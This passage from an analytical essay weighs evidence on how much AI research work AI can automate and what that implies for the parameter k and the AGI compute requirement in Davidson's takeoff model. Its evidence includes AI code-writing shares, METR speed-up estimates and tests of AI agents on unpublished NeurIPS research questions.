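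None of these figures measures the share of a pool that AI can automate. The code figure covers only one activity. If writing code made up a quarter of the value of research work, doing 80% of it would be 20% of the research pool, and less if people still had to check every line. The 26% figure is closer to the measure needed for k because it covers research as a whole, but people supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. The Census figure counts firms, so a firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot counts as much as a firm that has automated half its work. It also leaves out what AI could do at firms that don't use it.

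Treating the figures as comparable gives very different values of k, depending on which ones are used. On the evenly spread curve, comparing 26% of research with 22% of firms gives a k of about 1.6, while comparing 80% of code with 22% of firms gives about 800.

The growth in AI-written code bears on Erdil and Barnett's argument. They listed agency and long projects among the obstacles to automating research, and AI has since improved enough at both to write most of the code at one leading company. This suggests that AI can acquire such skills in programming before it can use them equally well elsewhere, but it doesn't show why. Programming may need less effective compute, or AI companies may have worked harder on it.

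The speed of research gives another estimate of the share of research that AI has automated. METR's estimates imply that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Under the formulas in Davidson's model, that speed-up would require AI to have automated between 16% and 41% of research, depending on how much extra work AI does on its tasks. Anthropic's 26% lies within that range. But if extra labour helps research as little as Kwa assumes, with an α of 0.2, the same speed-up would require 93% automation.

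Even a reliable figure for research would leave k undetermined, because AI might be doing well at research simply because all work takes less training than Davidson assumed. Suppose AI really can do 26% of research and the largest training runs have reached 1e29 FLOP of effective compute, roughly where twelvefold annual growth from the late-2024 level would put them. With a gap of 4 OOMs on the evenly spread curve, AI will be able to do all research at about 5e32 FLOP. That is compatible with every row of this table:

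| k | Training requirement for AGI | Share of the goods pool that AI can do now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5e32 FLOP | 26% |
| 10 | 5e33 FLOP | 6% |
| 100 | 5e34 FLOP | none |
| 2,000 | 1e36 FLOP | none |

To keep Davidson's original AGI requirement of 1e36 FLOP, k would have to be about 2,000. If k is 1, AGI requires about 1/2,000 of the effective compute he assumed. A good measurement of the goods pool would rule out some of the rows, but the number of firms that use AI is too crude a measure.

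Other evidence suggests the true research share may be lower than the companies' figures imply. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

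OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours, so most of those tasks were not automated in Davidson's sense.

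Two rejected papers are a very small sample, but they fit the view that AI's advantage in research is largest for engineering and smallest for scientific judgement. We can't tell from them whether k is above or below 1 for the harder tasks. To find out, someone would have to give AI equally demanding projects in law, medicine or management and ask experienced people in those fields to judge the results.
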